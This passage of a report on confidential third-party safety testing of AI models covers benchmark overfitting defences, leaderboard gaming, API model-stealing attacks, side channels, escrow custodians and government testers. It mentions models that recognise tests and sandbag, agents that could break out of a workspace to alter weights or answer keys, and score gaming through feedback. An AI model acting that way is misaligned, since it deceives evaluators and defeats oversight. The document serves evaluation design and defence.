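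Rounding the scores doesn't help much unless it is very coarse. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack works as long as the error in each reported score is at most $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of questions. For 1,000 questions, that is about 3 percentage points. Coarser rounding would hide real differences between many models.

### Rationing the feedback

A more careful approach is to release new information only when it is needed. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), this takes the form of an algorithm called Thresholdout. It needs a practice set, which the developer can use freely, and a hidden set of the same kind. Let $p$ be a model's score on the practice set and $q$ its score on the hidden set. The algorithm returns

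$$\text{answer}=\begin{cases}p & \text{if } |q-p|\le T+\text{noise}\\ q+\text{noise} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With a threshold $T$ of 4 points, if a model scores 80% on the practice set and 78% on the hidden set, the developer will usually get the answer 80% and learn only that the two scores are close. If the hidden score is 70%, the developer gets an answer near 70%, and the algorithm deducts one from a fixed budget of such corrections. It stops answering when the budget runs out. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of accurate answers can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the number of corrections grows no faster than the square of that size.

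One experiment tested Thresholdout on random data, with 10,000 records in each set and 10,000 attributes per record. The labels were coin flips, so no classifier could truly be more than 50% accurate. When an analyst used the hidden set to help choose 500 attributes and then used it again to test the result, the reported accuracy was over 63%. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting, although its settings were looser than the proof requires.

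A safety evaluator has to publish a practice set that closely resembles the secret questions, which gives the lab something to train on. The answers can also be off by as much as the threshold.

The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's own solution, doesn't need a practice set. It shows a new score only if the model beats the best score so far by more than a fixed step, and it rounds the new score to a multiple of that step. With a step of 2 points, five runs might look like this:

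| Run | Actual score | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.3% | 62% |
| 2 | 62.9% | 62% |
| 3 | 64.6% | 64% |
| 4 | 65.9% | 64% |
| 5 | 66.3% | 66% |

The random answers in the voting attack rarely beat the previous best by a full step, so the attacker can't tell which ones to keep. Blum and Hardt prove that after $k$ runs, the error in the best score shown is at most of the order

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

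With an ordinary leaderboard, the voting attack can produce an error of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ after $k$ runs on $n$ questions. Going from 10 to 1,000 runs on 1,000 questions makes that error ten times larger, while the Ladder's error bound rises by about 14%.

However, the bound is too loose to be reassuring for a test of ordinary size. For 1,000 questions and ten runs, the formula in the proof allows an error of about 30 points at 95% confidence, even with the best step size. The experiments are more encouraging. A version of the Ladder that sets its own step size showed only a small bias in an attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 labels. It also produced almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard when applied to 1,785 real submissions from a competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests.

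The protection is weaker if one lab can pose as several. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions the Ladder needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. The evaluator should therefore count all of a lab's submissions together.

The Ladder also has a drawback that matters more for safety than for competitions. It reports the best score so far, so the score shown stays the same if a lab's next model is less safe than its last. An evaluator could use the Ladder to give a lab feedback during development, but would need a separate set of unused questions to decide whether the finished model is safe.

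### How often does this happen?

Ordinary reuse of a test seems to do much less damage than it could in theory. Allouah and Duchi cite a review of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting. This may be because, as Blum and Hardt point out, researchers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect already following the Ladder.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested a stricter version of the Ladder on AI agents that developed models for eight datasets. After each attempt, an agent learned only whether it had beaten its previous best. These agents did at least as well as agents that saw full scores, so the restriction may hinder an honest developer very little.

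It also allows a tighter guarantee. If an agent makes at most $T$ attempts, there are at most $N_j=\binom{T-1}{j-1}$ ways to arrive at its $j$th improvement. The margin of error for that model's score is then

$$\varepsilon_j=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}$$

where $\delta_j$ is the accepted chance of error at that step. With 50 attempts, up to seven improvements and 5,000 test items, the margin grows from 2.4 points for the first model to 4.7 for the seventh. With 1,000 items, it would grow from 5.3 to 10.5 points.

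*Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) proves that one bit of feedback per attempt can be enough for a search run by a language model to raise its measured score without any real improvement. The proof concerns programs that recognise particular test cases and treat them differently. This works only when the possible cases are few enough to guess. A safety test built from a few templates would therefore be easier to game than one with varied questions.

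Reporting several scores also makes a test easier to overfit. Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks with routers. In one version, the attacker saw a router's score on each task, but only if no earlier submission had beaten it on every task. In the other, the attacker saw only the overall score, and only when it set a new record. With separate task scores, the final router came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials, compared with 49% with the overall score.

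A safety evaluator would usually want separate scores, since a single average could hide a serious weakness in an area such as biology. But these attacks took 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others. They pose little risk to an evaluator that tests a few models a year, with a person approving each run. Reuse is a bigger concern for a test that runs automatically for years. By 2024, ARC Prize had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026).

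### Choosing the best of 27 models

A lab can benefit from repeated tests even if it learns nothing about the questions, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena, where users write their own prompts and vote for the better of two anonymous answers, let developers do this. Meta tested 27 private versions there in the run-up to the release of Llama 4.

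Even when the questions stay hidden, a lab can get an inflated score by chance if it tests many versions of a model and reports the best result. Suppose it tests 27 versions on 1,000 questions, and each has a true accuracy of 75%. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best score will be about 2.7 points too high on average. With 100 questions, it will be almost 9 points too high. Real versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the inflation would usually be smaller.

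Singh and colleagues tried this. Several of them work at Cohere, which has models on the Arena. The team submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097.

LMArena, which operates the Arena, disputed the size of the effect. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a lab that publishes only the higher of two scores benefits from that noise. LMArena is more convincing on the simulations, which depend on how much the versions are assumed to differ. Singh and colleagues put the simulated gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena estimates a gain of about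 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in.

The Arena still lets developers test several private versions. The score of a model tested this way stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after its release, under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026.

An evaluator with a fixed set of questions can do something similar by letting the lab choose its best version on one part of the test, then scoring that version once on the unused questions. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes splitting the questions many times and averaging the results, which makes better use of a small test. Either way, each score is based on fewer questions, so the margin of error grows.

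Singh and colleagues would also ban developers from withdrawing scores and limit how many versions they can test at once, for example to three. In a double-blind evaluation, the enclave could record every run in a public log, so a lab couldn't hide the bad ones. But a lab might then avoid testing early versions, when problems are easiest to fix.

### What answers reveal about the model

The output also poses a risk to the lab. If the evaluator receives the model's answers, as AVERI did in the Gemini test, it could use them to train another model to imitate the first, a practice called distillation. A thousand answers are far too few to copy a model's general ability, but they might be enough to pass on a narrow skill. The added risk is small for a model already on sale, but greater for an unreleased one, or for a version that lacks safeguards and gives detailed answers to dangerous questions.

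The lab can avoid this by insisting that a program grade the answers inside the enclave and release only the scores. But the evaluator's staff then can't read the answers, so they may not notice when the grading program makes mistakes.

Detailed probabilities reveal more about a model than its text does. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used them to recover the last layer of commercial models. This layer converts the model's hidden state, a list of $h$ numbers, into a raw score for every token in the vocabulary.

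Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers and the vocabulary has four tokens. One prompt gives the scores (1, 0, 2, 1) and another gives (0, 1, 1, 3). Every other prompt must then give a combination of these two lists, such as (2, 1, 5, 5), which is twice the first plus the second. An attacker can count the linearly independent lists to learn that $h$, the size of the hidden state, is 2. With more algebra, the attacker can recover the layer's weights, up to an unknown transformation.

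The APIs that Carlini and colleagues attacked returned only the probabilities of the top few tokens, but they let customers raise the score of any token they chose. By raising different tokens, the researchers reconstructed the full list of scores. For less than $20, they extracted the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found that the models' hidden states contained 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, respectively. They estimated that extracting the last layer of a version of GPT-3.5 would have cost up to about $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive.

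Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the last layer. Hiding the probabilities doesn't stop the attack if customers can still raise tokens' scores, because another version works with only the model's chosen token. Adding noise would help but could make the model's output less useful.

In a double-blind evaluation, the evaluator wouldn't need these tricks if the lab agreed to release the full list of probabilities for every token. An answer of 1,000 tokens gives 1,000 lists, so 17 such answers would be enough to measure a hidden state of 16,000 numbers. The lab can prevent this by releasing only the probabilities of the answer options. With four options per question, the lists have at most four independent directions, however many questions there are. These probabilities are enough for a multiple-choice test, but not for studying how close a model came to giving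 a dangerous written answer.

Later attacks have targeted methods that try to hide a model or its input without full cryptography. Das and colleagues report that researchers have recovered weights from systems that only shuffle them. Others have reconstructed users' inputs from the activations exchanged when two parties each run part of a model. These defenses are faster than MPC, but an evaluator shouldn't assume they are as secure.

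### Lengths, timing and traffic

Encryption hides the content of a message but not when someone sends it or roughly how long it is. Das and colleagues list input length, batch size, token count and communication volume among the things an encrypted system can still leak. Some of the papers they reviewed include these leaks in their security analysis, while others exclude them or don't mention them.

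In a safety test, the length of an answer can reveal the result. A refusal might be 50 tokens long and a full answer 1,000. At 30 milliseconds per token, the refusal takes 1.5 seconds and the full answer takes 30. If the lab hosts the enclave and the questions run one at a time, the lab could use these times to work out which questions its model refused. It wouldn't know what the questions were, but it would learn the result of almost every one, even though the two sides had agreed to release only a total.

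To prevent this, the program can send all its results at the end and make every answer take the same number of steps. If answers average 300 tokens and the limit is 1,000, running every answer to the limit more than triples the work. The extra computation is manageable in an enclave but would be very demanding under MPC.

Large models can leak information in another way, because the GPUs that share a model exchange data in patterns that depend on its design. In their report on the 2024 pilot, Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of this traffic could reveal proprietary information about the model, and leave the problem to future research. An independent cloud operator might learn how the lab split its model across machines or, in a mixture-of-experts model, which experts handled a question.

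Carlini and colleagues mention an earlier attack in which a program recovered the size of every hidden layer in a model running on the same server. Giving the test its own machines would keep out other customers' programs, but not the operator. Sending a constant stream of data between the GPUs would hide more, but it would take up bandwidth that the model could otherwise use.

### Contamination from before the test

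Sealing a test doesn't protect questions the lab has already received. If an evaluator once sent them through the lab's ordinary API, the lab may still have them in its logs. Singh and colleagues point out that developers who serve their own models to Chatbot Arena can collect every prompt those models receive. When the researchers went from one private model version to three, the share of Arena prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

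An evaluator should therefore record where each question has been and leave out any that it has sent to a lab in readable form. This could rule out most of an older test. It also makes new models harder to compare with old ones, because the old scores came from questions the evaluator can no longer use.

Some questions are contaminated even though nobody leaked them. An evaluator might base a question on a published paper or an old exam that is also in the lab's training data. A contractor might write questions for the evaluator and similar training examples for a lab. Near-duplicates are especially hard to avoid in narrow fields, where there may be only a few sensible ways to test a piece of knowledge.

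In principle, a program in an enclave could compare the hidden questions with the lab's training data and report only the number of matches. But the lab would have to supply all its training data, which it may guard as closely as the weights. A simple text search would also miss paraphrases and translations.

Writing new questions after the lab has finished training the model is more reliable, but it takes a lot of work. Replacing a fifth of a 500-question test every year would take about 340 candidate questions and 1,000 expert reviews, if they needed as much reviewing as SWE-bench Verified did. The new questions might also be harder or easier than the old ones. To tell whether the model or the test had changed, the evaluator would have to keep some old questions in each new edition, even though those are the most likely to have leaked.

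## Which safety tests can be run this way?

A sealed run works best when evaluators can write the whole test in advance, which they can't do for many safety tests. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists four kinds of assessment: whether a model can help with large-scale harm, whether it tends to deceive or sabotage, whether its safeguards hold up under attack, and how much it helps real people carry out harmful tasks.

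Each kind of test can take several forms. To test a model's knowledge of pathogens, an evaluator could ask multiple-choice questions, hold a long conversation, or give the model laboratory software and a goal. The form determines what the sealed setting has to support. The MPC times below use the earlier projection of 115 seconds per pass for a model with 70 billion weights.

| Form of test | What it needs | MPC | Enclave |
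|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | One pass per question | About 16 hours for 500 questions | Easy |
| Single prompts graded for harmful content | A written answer and a judgement of it | Only with very short answers | Works, as in the Gemini test |
| Long reasoning | Thousands of tokens per question | Weeks per question | Works |
| Agents | Tools, often a network, and many steps | Years for a long run | Works if the tools are sealed too |
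| Adaptive red-teaming | An attacker who sees each answer | Over a day per 1,000-token answer | Works |
| Fine-tuning | Permission to change the weights | Impractical | Works on one eight-GPU machine |
| White-box study | Activations or gradients | Simple measurements planned in advance | Works, but only tried on an open model |

### Fixed questions

Multiple-choice tests suit MPC, but the model has to answer without reasoning first, and a model trained to reason at length may do much worse that way. An evaluator trying to rule out a dangerous ability would then be measuring a weaker version of the model. The model can reason before answering if the test runs in an enclave instead.

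MPC could also handle token-level log-likelihood audits, which Trask and colleagues mention and which normally require the weights. These audits measure the probability a model assigns to a text that the evaluator supplies. For example, the evaluator could write a correct and a subtly wrong version of a hazardous procedure and check which one the model assigns a higher probability. The model doesn't have to generate text, so it can process each version in a single pass.

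Prompts that test for harmful content are harder to run because the model has to write an answer. The parties could cap answers at 50 tokens, which is often enough to tell a refusal from compliance. Each question would then take about 1.6 hours, and ten pairs of machines would finish 500 questions in a little over three days, not counting the grading. However, a short extract can mislead, because a model may open with a warning and then give full instructions, or agree and then provide nothing useful.

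Long reasoning rules out MPC, but an enclave can handle it and could give evaluators more information than they usually get. Hurel and colleagues classify a model's raw reasoning, as opposed to a summary, as requiring more than basic access. A program in the enclave could search the raw reasoning for signs that the model is holding back and release only a count. This would have helped when METR tested OpenAI's o3 and warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning deliberate underperformance. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which cites this case, concludes that METR could not have detected sandbagging without access to the model's internal reasoning.

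### Agents and attackers

An agent test may need code execution, network access and login credentials as well as a model. In an enclave, the evaluator can run a simulated company network alongside the model. Any outside connection could leak information. If the agent searches the real web, the search engine's operator receives its queries, and a query about a particular software flaw could reveal the task. The evaluator can avoid this by copying the relevant websites into the enclave, but the agent may then fail because the copy lacks a page it could easily have found online.

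Hacking tests carry an extra risk because an agent with a command line on the machine that holds the weights and the answer key could break out of its workspace and read or change them. It is safer to run the agent's tools in a separate protected virtual machine, which both sides also attest. Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could itself catch a model that tampered with its weights or test software, because the hash would no longer match and the enclave would halt. But the chip's report covers software only as it loads, so the test program would have to keep checking itself during the run to catch later changes. The program also needs its own rules for when to stop, because people outside can't watch the agent and the host can only switch the machine off.

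Red-teamers attack a model's safeguards and base each attempt on the model's last answer, so they need to see the answers as they come. The lab still doesn't see the attacks. Ten answers of 1,000 tokens each would take about 13 days under MPC, while a model in an enclave answers at close to normal speed. The evaluator could also put an attacking model inside the enclave and receive only the number of successful attacks. Studies of how much a model helps real people can't keep the answers inside the enclave, because the participants have to read them.

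Only some of a lab's safeguards can be tested inside an enclave. The lab can load the filters that check each prompt and answer there, but its staff can't investigate suspicious accounts if they can't see the prompts. The evaluator would have to test those investigations outside the enclave, with attacks it is willing to reveal to the lab.

### Fine-tuning to draw out hidden abilities

A lab may have trained a model to refuse questions about nerve agents without removing the knowledge. An evaluator can check for this by fine-tuning the model on a small set of examples and seeing whether it starts to answer. The evaluator needs permission to change the weights but doesn't need to see them.

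*Trusting What You Cannot See* (March 2026), a paper on checking fine-tuning services, called running whole fine-tuning jobs in enclaves impractical for large models because of memory limits and overhead. Verma and Drean published measurements in June that suggest otherwise, at least for models that fit on one eight-GPU machine.

| Model (billions of weights) | GPUs | Method | Loss of throughput | Time for a job that normally takes 10 hours |
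|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31) | 8 H200 | Full fine-tuning | 18.0% | 12.2 hours |
| Gemma 4 (31) | 8 H200 | LoRA | 32.3% | 14.8 hours |
| Llama 3.3 (70) | 8 B300 | Full fine-tuning | 21.0% | 12.7 hours |
| Llama 3.3 (70) | 8 B300 | LoRA | 29.7% | 14.2 hours |

LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. This takes less computation per step than training all the weights, but the processor still has to coordinate almost as much work, so the fixed delays of confidential mode take up a larger share of the time. Each figure compares a single run in confidential mode with a single run in normal mode, so small differences between rows may not mean much.

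Under MPC, fine-tuning would take far more computation than answering questions. For each batch of examples, the parties would have to run the model forwards and then backwards to work out how each weight should change, and the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The parties would also need more precise numbers, which would slow every operation. In fixed-point numbers with 8 fractional bits, the smallest possible change to a weight is 1/256, and a single step of fine-tuning usually changes weights by much less.

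A model that has lost its refusals is more dangerous to leak than the original. The two sides should agree that the enclave will delete the altered weights and never release them.

### Looking inside the model

Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that evaluators need white-box access because some models recognise when they are being tested. Such a model may behave better in the test than it would in use, and its reasoning does not always show that it has recognised the test. With access to the model's activations, an evaluator can look for internal signs of this recognition. The evaluator can also use steering, which means changing the activations while the model runs to strengthen or weaken a concept.

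MPC can support a little of this work. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results to estimate, for example, whether the model represents a prompt as a test. The parties already hold shares of every activation, so this adds very little overhead to a pass. But researchers usually build a probe by exploring the model's activations, which they couldn't read under MPC.

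Enclaves allow a wider range of tests. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025), Tlaie and Farrell argued for secure tests that go beyond a model's answers, and Tlaie tried this in 2026 at Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. Pour Demain's design limits the evaluator to tools for recording activations, steering them, seeing which experts a mixture-of-experts model used, and calculating how small changes to the input would affect the result. Other controls restrict and monitor the data that leaves the enclave.

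The trial ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight H200 GPUs in confidential mode. It recorded activations with vllm-lens, an open-source vLLM add-on from the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company supplied the platform, report that confidential mode added 33–38% overhead.

Most of that overhead comes from turning off CUDA Graphs, a feature that lets vLLM replay recorded GPU instructions with a single command. vllm-lens has to turn it off because a replay skips Python code, including the hooks that vllm-lens uses to copy out the activations as each layer runs. Without CUDA Graphs, the processor sends hundreds of separate instructions for each token, and confidential mode adds a delay to each one.

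McCann-Sayles and Verma also give times for vLLM with recording off and no hooks. The times below exclude GLM-5.1, whose figures they list separately.

| Setup | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Overhead | GLM-5.1's overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded instructions | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Recording off, no hooks | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| Recording off, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

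Switching off the recording raised the overhead from 11.1% to 33.1%, and the hooks added only about five percentage points. These figures leave out the larger slowdown, which happens with or without an enclave. In normal mode, a run with vllm-lens took about 3.5 times as long as an ordinary one. In confidential mode, it took almost five times as long as an ordinary unprotected run.

Better software could recover some of this time. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest switching off the recording only for the layers under study. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how the interpretability company added activation recording to a highly optimised inference engine and ran it overnight on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights. That work wasn't about confidential mode, but it suggests that a fast engine can also record activations.

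The cloud company Lambda lists GLM-5.1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and copy the model. So no lab had to decide whether Pour Demain's controls on outgoing data were strict enough to protect a secret model.

Letting activations leave the enclave would be a hard decision, because they are large and can reveal the model's weights. If a model has 80 layers that each pass on 16,000 numbers, at two bytes per number, its activations take up about 2.6 MB per token, or 2.6 GB for a 1,000-token answer. An evaluator who could record the inputs and outputs of one matrix multiplication would need about 16,000 independent examples to solve for every weight in the matrix, apart from rounding errors. It would be safer to analyse the activations inside the enclave and release only a summary, such as how often a probe detected suspicion.

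*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that would give evaluators useful signals without exposing the weights. It describes the confidential hardware as ready for production and the interface as a design still to be built and tested. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), the programme for a November event with Pour Demain, includes a proposal for a European pilot. The programme advertises 5–7% extra time on a 744-billion-weight model, which matches GLM-5.1's overhead in ordinary use. An evaluator who records activations with the current tools should expect the higher figure.

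### Who grades the answers?

Exact matching is the easiest kind of grading to keep private, both under MPC and in an enclave. It also works for agent tasks with a checkable result, such as a secret phrase that the agent can read only by breaking into a simulated server.

Free-text answers need to be graded by a judge, which can be another model inside the enclave. *Auditor in a box* describes a prototype in which both sides sign a plan that fixes the judge, its instructions and the form of the output, which can be as short as one bit. The judge is an open model, so both sides can study it beforehand, but a lab could also use it to train its own model to phrase dangerous answers in ways that the judge accepts. To counter this, *Auditor in a box* suggests choosing at random among several judges during the run and letting each side add a hidden filter that looks for attempts to manipulate the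 judge.

Even unintentional errors by the judge can distort the result when harmful answers are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will flag about 18 harmful answers and 20 harmless ones. The evaluator will see a rate of 3.8% instead of 2%, and more than half of the flagged answers will be mistakes. If the evaluator has measured the judge's error rates on similar public answers, it can correct the overall rate, but it still won't know which answers were harmful.

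*Auditor in a box* includes an appeals process in which the flagged party can supply evidence to clear itself. In a double-blind evaluation, an independent reviewer would have to supply that evidence on the lab's behalf, as with disputed questions.

People can also grade the answers outside the enclave, as AVERI's staff did in the Gemini test. Human graders can notice an alarming answer that the grading rules don't cover, but the lab has to let the evaluator keep the answers.

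### What a total hides from the evaluator

Suppose a model scores 30% on 500 hidden questions about cyberattacks. It may lack the skill, but it may also have refused half the questions, run out of space before finishing its answers, or given correct answers in a format that the grading program didn't recognise. An evaluator who could read the transcripts would probably spot any of these problems quickly, but one who received only the total score might report that a dangerous model was safe.

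Weak prompting is harder to detect. Evaluators often need to revise the instructions and tools several times before they can trust a low score. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators often have little time and limited information. A sealed run makes this worse if the lab has to approve every change to the code.

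The evaluator can fix some problems beforehand by running its code on the lab's mock model. A mock can't show how the real model reacts to a prompt, so the evaluator should also send public practice questions to the real model and read the answers.

The enclave can also release a little more than a total, such as separate counts of answers that were correct, wrong, refused, cut off or in an unreadable format. For 500 questions, these five counts carry at most about 31 bits of information, compared with nine for a single total. That is far too little to reveal the questions or the weights, but the counts would show if the model had refused 250 times.

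If the lab agrees, the evaluator can also read a random sample of transcripts. If 10% of the runs were broken, a sample of 30 would include at least one broken run about 96% of the time. Catching rarer faults as reliably would require a larger sample.

Some questions come up only after the first results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on evaluators who work inside labs, recommends a procedure for requesting more access during a review, because it is hard to anticipate every need. For a sealed test, the two sides could agree in advance on a number of follow-up runs and a limit on the total information those runs may release.

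### Giving the lab something to fix

The lab loses information too, because it sees neither the prompts nor the answers. An engineer who learns only that a model gave 60 harmful answers to 500 prompts can't reproduce the failures or tell whether they have a common cause.

The evaluator could disclose a random 30 of the 60 failed prompts to the lab and keep the other 30 secret. Suppose the lab retrains the model, which then handles 28 of the disclosed prompts safely. If it also handles 22 of the secret prompts safely, the lab has probably fixed much of the underlying weakness, but if it handles only 4, the lab has mostly taught it to refuse the disclosed prompts. The original model may also answer a few prompts safely on a second try by chance, so the evaluator should rerun it for comparison. The evaluator has to replace the 30 disclosed prompts before testing another model from that lab.

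The evaluator could also disclose the failures only after retiring the test. This keeps the questions usable for longer, but the lab may learn of the failures too late to fix the model before release. If a failure is serious, the evaluator could write new prompts that expose the same weakness and send those to the lab immediately. This takes more expert time and still gives the lab a hint about the hidden questions, but the original questions never leave the enclave in a form the lab can read.

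## Would a trusted third party or a simpler arrangement do as well?

MPC and enclaves both substitute for an outsider whom the lab and the evaluator completely trust. A real organisation could also fill that role, as a trusted third party (escrow) that both sides allow to hold the model and the questions in readable form and run the test. Kaggle does something similar when it scores competition entries on data the entrants can't see, though a stolen entry is worth far less than a frontier model.

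### How an escrow test would run

Trask and colleagues know of no lab that has given an outside evaluator a frontier model's weights in readable form to protect a benchmark, so the following is a sketch of how an escrow test could work.

1. The lab, the evaluator and the custodian sign a contract. It fixes the test code, the grading rule, the form of the result and the date by which the custodian must delete everything.
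2. The custodian sets up a machine with no network connection in a locked room and records everyone who enters.
3. The lab and the evaluator deliver their secrets on encrypted drives. Even a model with a trillion weights fits on a single drive.
4. On the day of the test, each side enters its own decryption key. A thief who stole the drives before then would get nothing readable.
5. The custodian checks the hashes of the model and the questions against the commitments that the two sides published earlier, then runs the test.
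6. Staff carry the agreed result out of the room on paper.
7. The custodian wipes the machine and destroys the drives while both sides watch.

The last step shows that those drives are gone, but not that nobody copied the data first. For assurance against copying, both sides depend on the entry records, searches of people leaving the room and the staff's honesty.

The contract also has to settle who pays if something leaks. A small non-profit could not cover the loss of a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train, so it would need insurance or a government guarantee. Even then, damages would not undo the theft of the weights. The evaluator would also have to prove where a leaked question came from. It could word a few questions slightly differently in the custodian's copy, so that their wording would identify the source if they leaked.

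Moving the model may be harder than moving the drive, because labs build their inference code for their own data centres. Google's proprietary functions caused trouble in the Gemini test even though the model never left Google's cloud. The custodian could instead send an inspector to take control of one isolated machine in the lab's data centre. The weights would stay on the lab's premises, but the inspector would have to guard the machine, in a building full of the lab's employees, until the questions were removed from it.

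### What a custodian can do that a protocol can't

With a trusted custodian, the model runs at full speed, so a long agent run that would take years under secure multi-party computation (MPC) finishes in hours. The custodian can also fine-tune the model, record its activations or let a red-teamer talk to it, without waiting for anyone to adapt the software to confidential hardware.

Human judgement is probably the larger advantage. A person who reads the transcripts can spot faults that a total score would not show. Staff can then correct the fault and rerun the test under rules both sides agreed on beforehand, and they can examine any question the lab disputes. They can also describe a failure to the lab's engineers in general terms without quoting the prompt that caused it.

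This freedom makes the output harder to control. A single score reveals almost nothing about the questions, while a page of comments could reveal what several of them were about. The custodian's staff have to judge how much they can say, and nothing flags a careless remark.

### One place to steal from

A custodian that serves several labs becomes an attractive target, because one break-in could expose several companies' models and several evaluators' questions. The custodian can reduce the damage by holding only one model at a time and keeping it encrypted until the test begins.

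Outsiders have mishandled this kind of material before. Hurel and colleagues, in a study from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, describe two cases. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. In the other case, a contractor for Anthropic left open a folder listing the websites its workers should use when helping to fine-tune Anthropic's models. The LLaMA case makes escrow look riskier than it is, because Meta sent out copies for recipients to use on their own computers, whereas a custodian would keep one copy on one machine. The open folder is the more worrying precedent because ordinary carelessness was enough to expose the material.

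Hurel and colleagues recommend controls that a custodian could adopt, including screened staff, login credentials that expire automatically, a duty to report incidents and a contractual duty to destroy data. These reduce the risk of theft and accidents but offer less protection against pressure from someone with legal or financial power over the custodian. A court or government could order the custodian to hand over what it holds, and a lab that provides most of its income could threaten to leave after a bad result. A staff member who has read the questions could also later take a job at a lab.

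### FrontierMath and who pays the custodian

Epoch AI, a research group, faced questions about its independence over FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems it announced in November 2024. OpenAI's o3 model later set a record on the benchmark, and many of the mathematicians who had written problems for it learned only afterwards that OpenAI had paid for the work.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set of 50 that Epoch was still finishing. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It had also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement.

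Epoch apologised for its poor communication and defended the benchmark. In a reply to the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, it said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But he said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-out set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

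Glazer's position seems right. OpenAI may have kept its word, but neither Epoch nor outsiders had any way to tell. A lab's competitors would also have reason to complain about a test if that lab owned the problems and solutions.

The held-out set gave less protection than Epoch's forum reply suggested by calling it "unseen-by-OpenAI". Epoch AI later explained that OpenAI would receive the 50 problems and only the solutions would stay hidden. A lab with the problems could pay mathematicians to solve them and train on the results. Because this would have to be deliberate and would take far more effort than copying an answer file, the arrangement does protect against accidental training on the solutions.

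Fifty problems are also too few to measure small differences reliably. For a model that can solve 25% of such problems, chance alone gives the score a 95% margin of about 12 percentage points either way. A 5-point gain from leaked solutions would probably be indistinguishable from chance.

A custodian of safety tests could avoid most of this. It could publish its funding and access terms before anyone writes a question, put every promise in writing and leave ownership of the questions with the evaluator. Fees could come from a common fund that all the labs pay into, so no single lab could punish it for a bad score.

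### Governments as testers

A government can offer guarantees that a private custodian can't. It already has guarded buildings and staff with security clearances, and it can prosecute people who leak classified material. But a government that tests models is usually both evaluator and custodian, so the lab doesn't get a neutral third party.

Labs have nevertheless given government testers extensive access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes its work with the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic supplied versions of its models with full safeguards, versions with none, and "helpful-only" variants, which don't refuse requests. It also gave the testers documents on the design and known weaknesses of its safeguards, and showed them the scores its misuse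 classifiers gave each attempt. AVERI received much less access in the Gemini test.

This kind of access makes for a stronger test of safeguards because attackers can practise on an undefended model and then add the defences back one at a time. It doesn't by itself hide the attacks from the lab. CAISI evidently sees a need for more protection in some cases. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026 on evaluations whose models, data or benchmarks must stay confidential, possibly for national security reasons.

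### Testing Claude on nuclear secrets

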